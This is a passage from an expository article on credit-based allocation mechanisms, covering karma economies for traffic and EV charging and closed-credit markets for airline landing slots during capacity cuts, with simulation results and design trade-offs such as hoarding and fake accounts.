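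These amounts are less than 1% of the group's total cost of about 331 million. Adjusting the boundaries to the aircraft's preferences reduced that total by only 0.04% compared with always drawing them halfway. The landing times were fixed in advance, so the aircraft could pay for room to manoeuvre but not for an earlier landing. An auction for the landing order might matter more.

The method is also too slow to resolve a conflict in flight. To calculate the payments, the planner has to solve the problem again for each aircraft, with that aircraft removed. The central calculation took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five.

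### Credits earned by giving way

Agents that meet repeatedly can bid for the right of way with credits they earned by yielding. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) proposed such a system for road intersections and called the credits "karma". They found that if every agent bids in its own interest, the result is nearly as good for the group as a centrally planned solution.

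*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) illustrates the mechanism with three cars. The blue car is in a hurry and bids 6 units of karma, while the orange car has 9 units and bids 3. Blue goes first and gives up its 6 units, which the system redistributes. Orange receives 3 of them, which raises its balance to 12 and gives it a better chance of winning later.

An agent that isn't in a hurry has a reason to bid low, because it can save its karma for another day. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a fast lane that has room for half the drivers. Each driver gets one token to use on either of two days, and is equally likely to be in a hurry or not on each day. If getting in is worth 9 to a driver in a hurry and 1 to any other, a driver who isn't in a hurry on the first day gains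 at most 1 by using the token. If everyone saves their token, the driver still has an even chance of getting in on the second day, when getting in is worth 5 on average, so saving is worth 2.5. Saving is the better choice whatever the others do, as long as getting in is worth more than three times as much to a driver in a hurry as to one who isn't.

In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) studied the endless version, in which random pairs from a large population compete for one turn at a time. They proved that there is always an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by bidding differently and the distribution of karma stays the same. They left open whether there is only one such equilibrium and whether learning agents would reach one.

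A simulation ran 200 agents through 1,000 encounters each. The penalty for waiting was usually 1, but occasionally 10. When agents cared enough about the future, the karma system was almost as efficient as an all-knowing enforcer that always favours the more urgent agent, and it shared the turns far more evenly. When agents cared only about the present, they bid everything they had. If each winner then paid the loser directly, all the karma ended up with a single agent at a time, and the system did no better than tossing a coin. Redistributing the payments to everyone preserved some of the turn-taking.

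Later work makes these predictions more plausible for agents that have to learn what karma is worth. *To Spend or to Gain* (Berriaud and Dörfler, 2024) presents a bidding strategy that adapts to experience. It proves that bids settle if everyone uses the strategy, and that with many users, nobody can gain much by abandoning it.

The 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues gives conditions under which the equilibrium also maximises "long-run Nash welfare", the product of each driver's average gain compared with never getting access. If one driver multiplies all its urgency figures by ten, the product for every possible outcome becomes ten times as large, and the outcomes keep the same ranking. A driver therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the scale of its needs.

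The same paper shows that its simple model doesn't always have an equilibrium. Suppose most drivers want the fast lane at nine o'clock and a few want it only at a quiet time. The few may pay less for each turn than they receive from redistribution, so their balances grow forever. The system can stop this by not paying agents whose balance has reached a cap.

*Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (Elokda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a charging station with limited power. Drivers have private deadlines and differ in urgency, and they bid karma for each hour of charging. In the calculated equilibrium, they did better on average than if the station served them in order of arrival or by earliest deadline. A driver with an early deadline but an unimportant trip could leave the power to someone who needed it more. The method assigns whole charging slots, so it doesn't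 show how well karma would divide a small cut in power among all the vehicles.

### Trading landing slots

Airlines hold landing slots months in advance, but bad weather can reduce the number of flights an airport can accept. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes that airlines then trade the remaining slots for reusable credits. Suppose an airport's capacity falls from 52 arrivals an hour to 39, so an airline with eight slots is now entitled to six. At 10 credits a slot, it can buy two more for 20 credits and land all eight flights, or sell one for 10 and land five.

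They prove that no such market can always have all of these properties:

- No airline is worse off for taking part.
- An airline that doesn't trade keeps its share of all credits.
- No further trade could benefit one participant without hurting another.
- Honest bidding is each airline's best strategy.

Their design guarantees the first two. To reduce the reward for lying, it can divide the airlines into groups, find a price in each and use the lowest for everybody. An airline then gains from a false bid only if the bid changes that common price. Whether more groups make this less likely depends on the market.

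The test of the design used San Francisco airport's schedule for 20 August 2026, with 591 arrivals by 52 airlines. In the mild scenario, capacity fell by a quarter for four hours. In the severe one, the airport closed for two hours and then ran at half capacity for five. The baseline was the usual method, which assigns slots in schedule order and then fills any gaps.

| Starting credits | Total cost, mild | Total cost, severe | Flights cancelled, severe |
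|---|---|---|---|
| No credit market | $72,200 | $6.08 million | 30 |
| Equal for every airline | $42,500 | $5.00 million | 51 |
| By the airline's cost of delay | $25,900 | $5.40 million | 34 |
| By number of seats | $29,800 | $5.35 million | 31 |
| By number of flights | $27,100 | $5.65 million | 33 |

The market reduced costs in every case, by 41% to 64% in the mild scenario and 7% to 18% in the severe one. The best way to distribute the starting credits depended on the scenario. Equal credits gave the lowest cost in the severe case, but did so by cancelling the most flights. The simulation counted only ticket refunds as the cost of a cancellation, so this result might change if the cost of stranded crews and rebooked passengers were included. The simulated airlines also bid according to their own costs, so the savings indicate what honest trading could achieve, not how much strategic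 airlines would lose or gain.

### Credits compared with money

Auctions that use money favour agents whose owners can afford to pay. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) tested auctions at a simulated intersection, where high bidders typically had about 30% less delay than low bidders, but the average delay for all drivers rose. A hospital with little money and a rich firm with a trivial errand might also bid the same amount for very different needs. Karma that agents cannot buy or sell removes the advantage of wealth, although a designer can restore some of it by giving large firms more credits initially, as in three of the four airport schemes.

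Karma bids are better at indicating when an agent is in more of a hurry than usual than which agent has the greater need. In the 2022 simulations by Elokda and colleagues, some agents were highly urgent more often than the rest, which were urgent 10% of the time.

| Agents that are urgent more often | Encounters they win with karma | Encounters they win if the more urgent agent always wins |
|---|---|---|
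| 10% of agents, urgent 20% of the time | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% of agents, urgent 50% of the time | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| Half of agents, urgent 20% of the time | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| Half of agents, urgent 50% of the time | 46.2% | 60.0% |

With karma, frequently urgent agents won slightly less than half their encounters because they spent their credits faster. So an agent gains nothing by treating every trip as an emergency. But an ambulance that really is urgent on every trip would also run out of credits. Designers can solve this by giving it a larger share of the redistributed credits, or by writing its priority into the safety rule so that it doesn't have to bid.

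Firms can exploit extra identities with both currencies. With money, one firm can pose as two cars and outbid the bus without paying, as in the VCG example. With karma, a firm can open extra accounts to collect more credits. If every new account starts with 10 credits and receives 1 more each day, a vehicle with five accounts starts with 50 and receives 5 a day.

Paying the agent that yields, instead of dividing the payment among everyone, stops idle accounts from earning a daily income. But it rewards agents for creating conflicts. A vehicle with no reason to cross could drive up to a busy crossing, bid nothing and collect the other vehicle's payment. Equal redistribution avoids this because a vehicle receives the same amount whether or not it takes part in a conflict. Designers who can verify who owns each vehicle should therefore prefer equal redistribution and open new accounts only for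 verified new participants.

Hoarding matters more with karma, because credits are only useful for winning later conflicts. When half the simulated agents were patient and half were impatient, the patient ones saved much more karma and won somewhat more often. A tax of 0.005 × balance², with the proceeds shared equally among the agents, evened out the difference. It took 0.5 units from an agent with 10 and 8 units from an agent with 40. Agents that valued the distant future as much as the present never bid more than 1 unit. Many then had no karma when they were in a hurry, and turns were shared much less equally.
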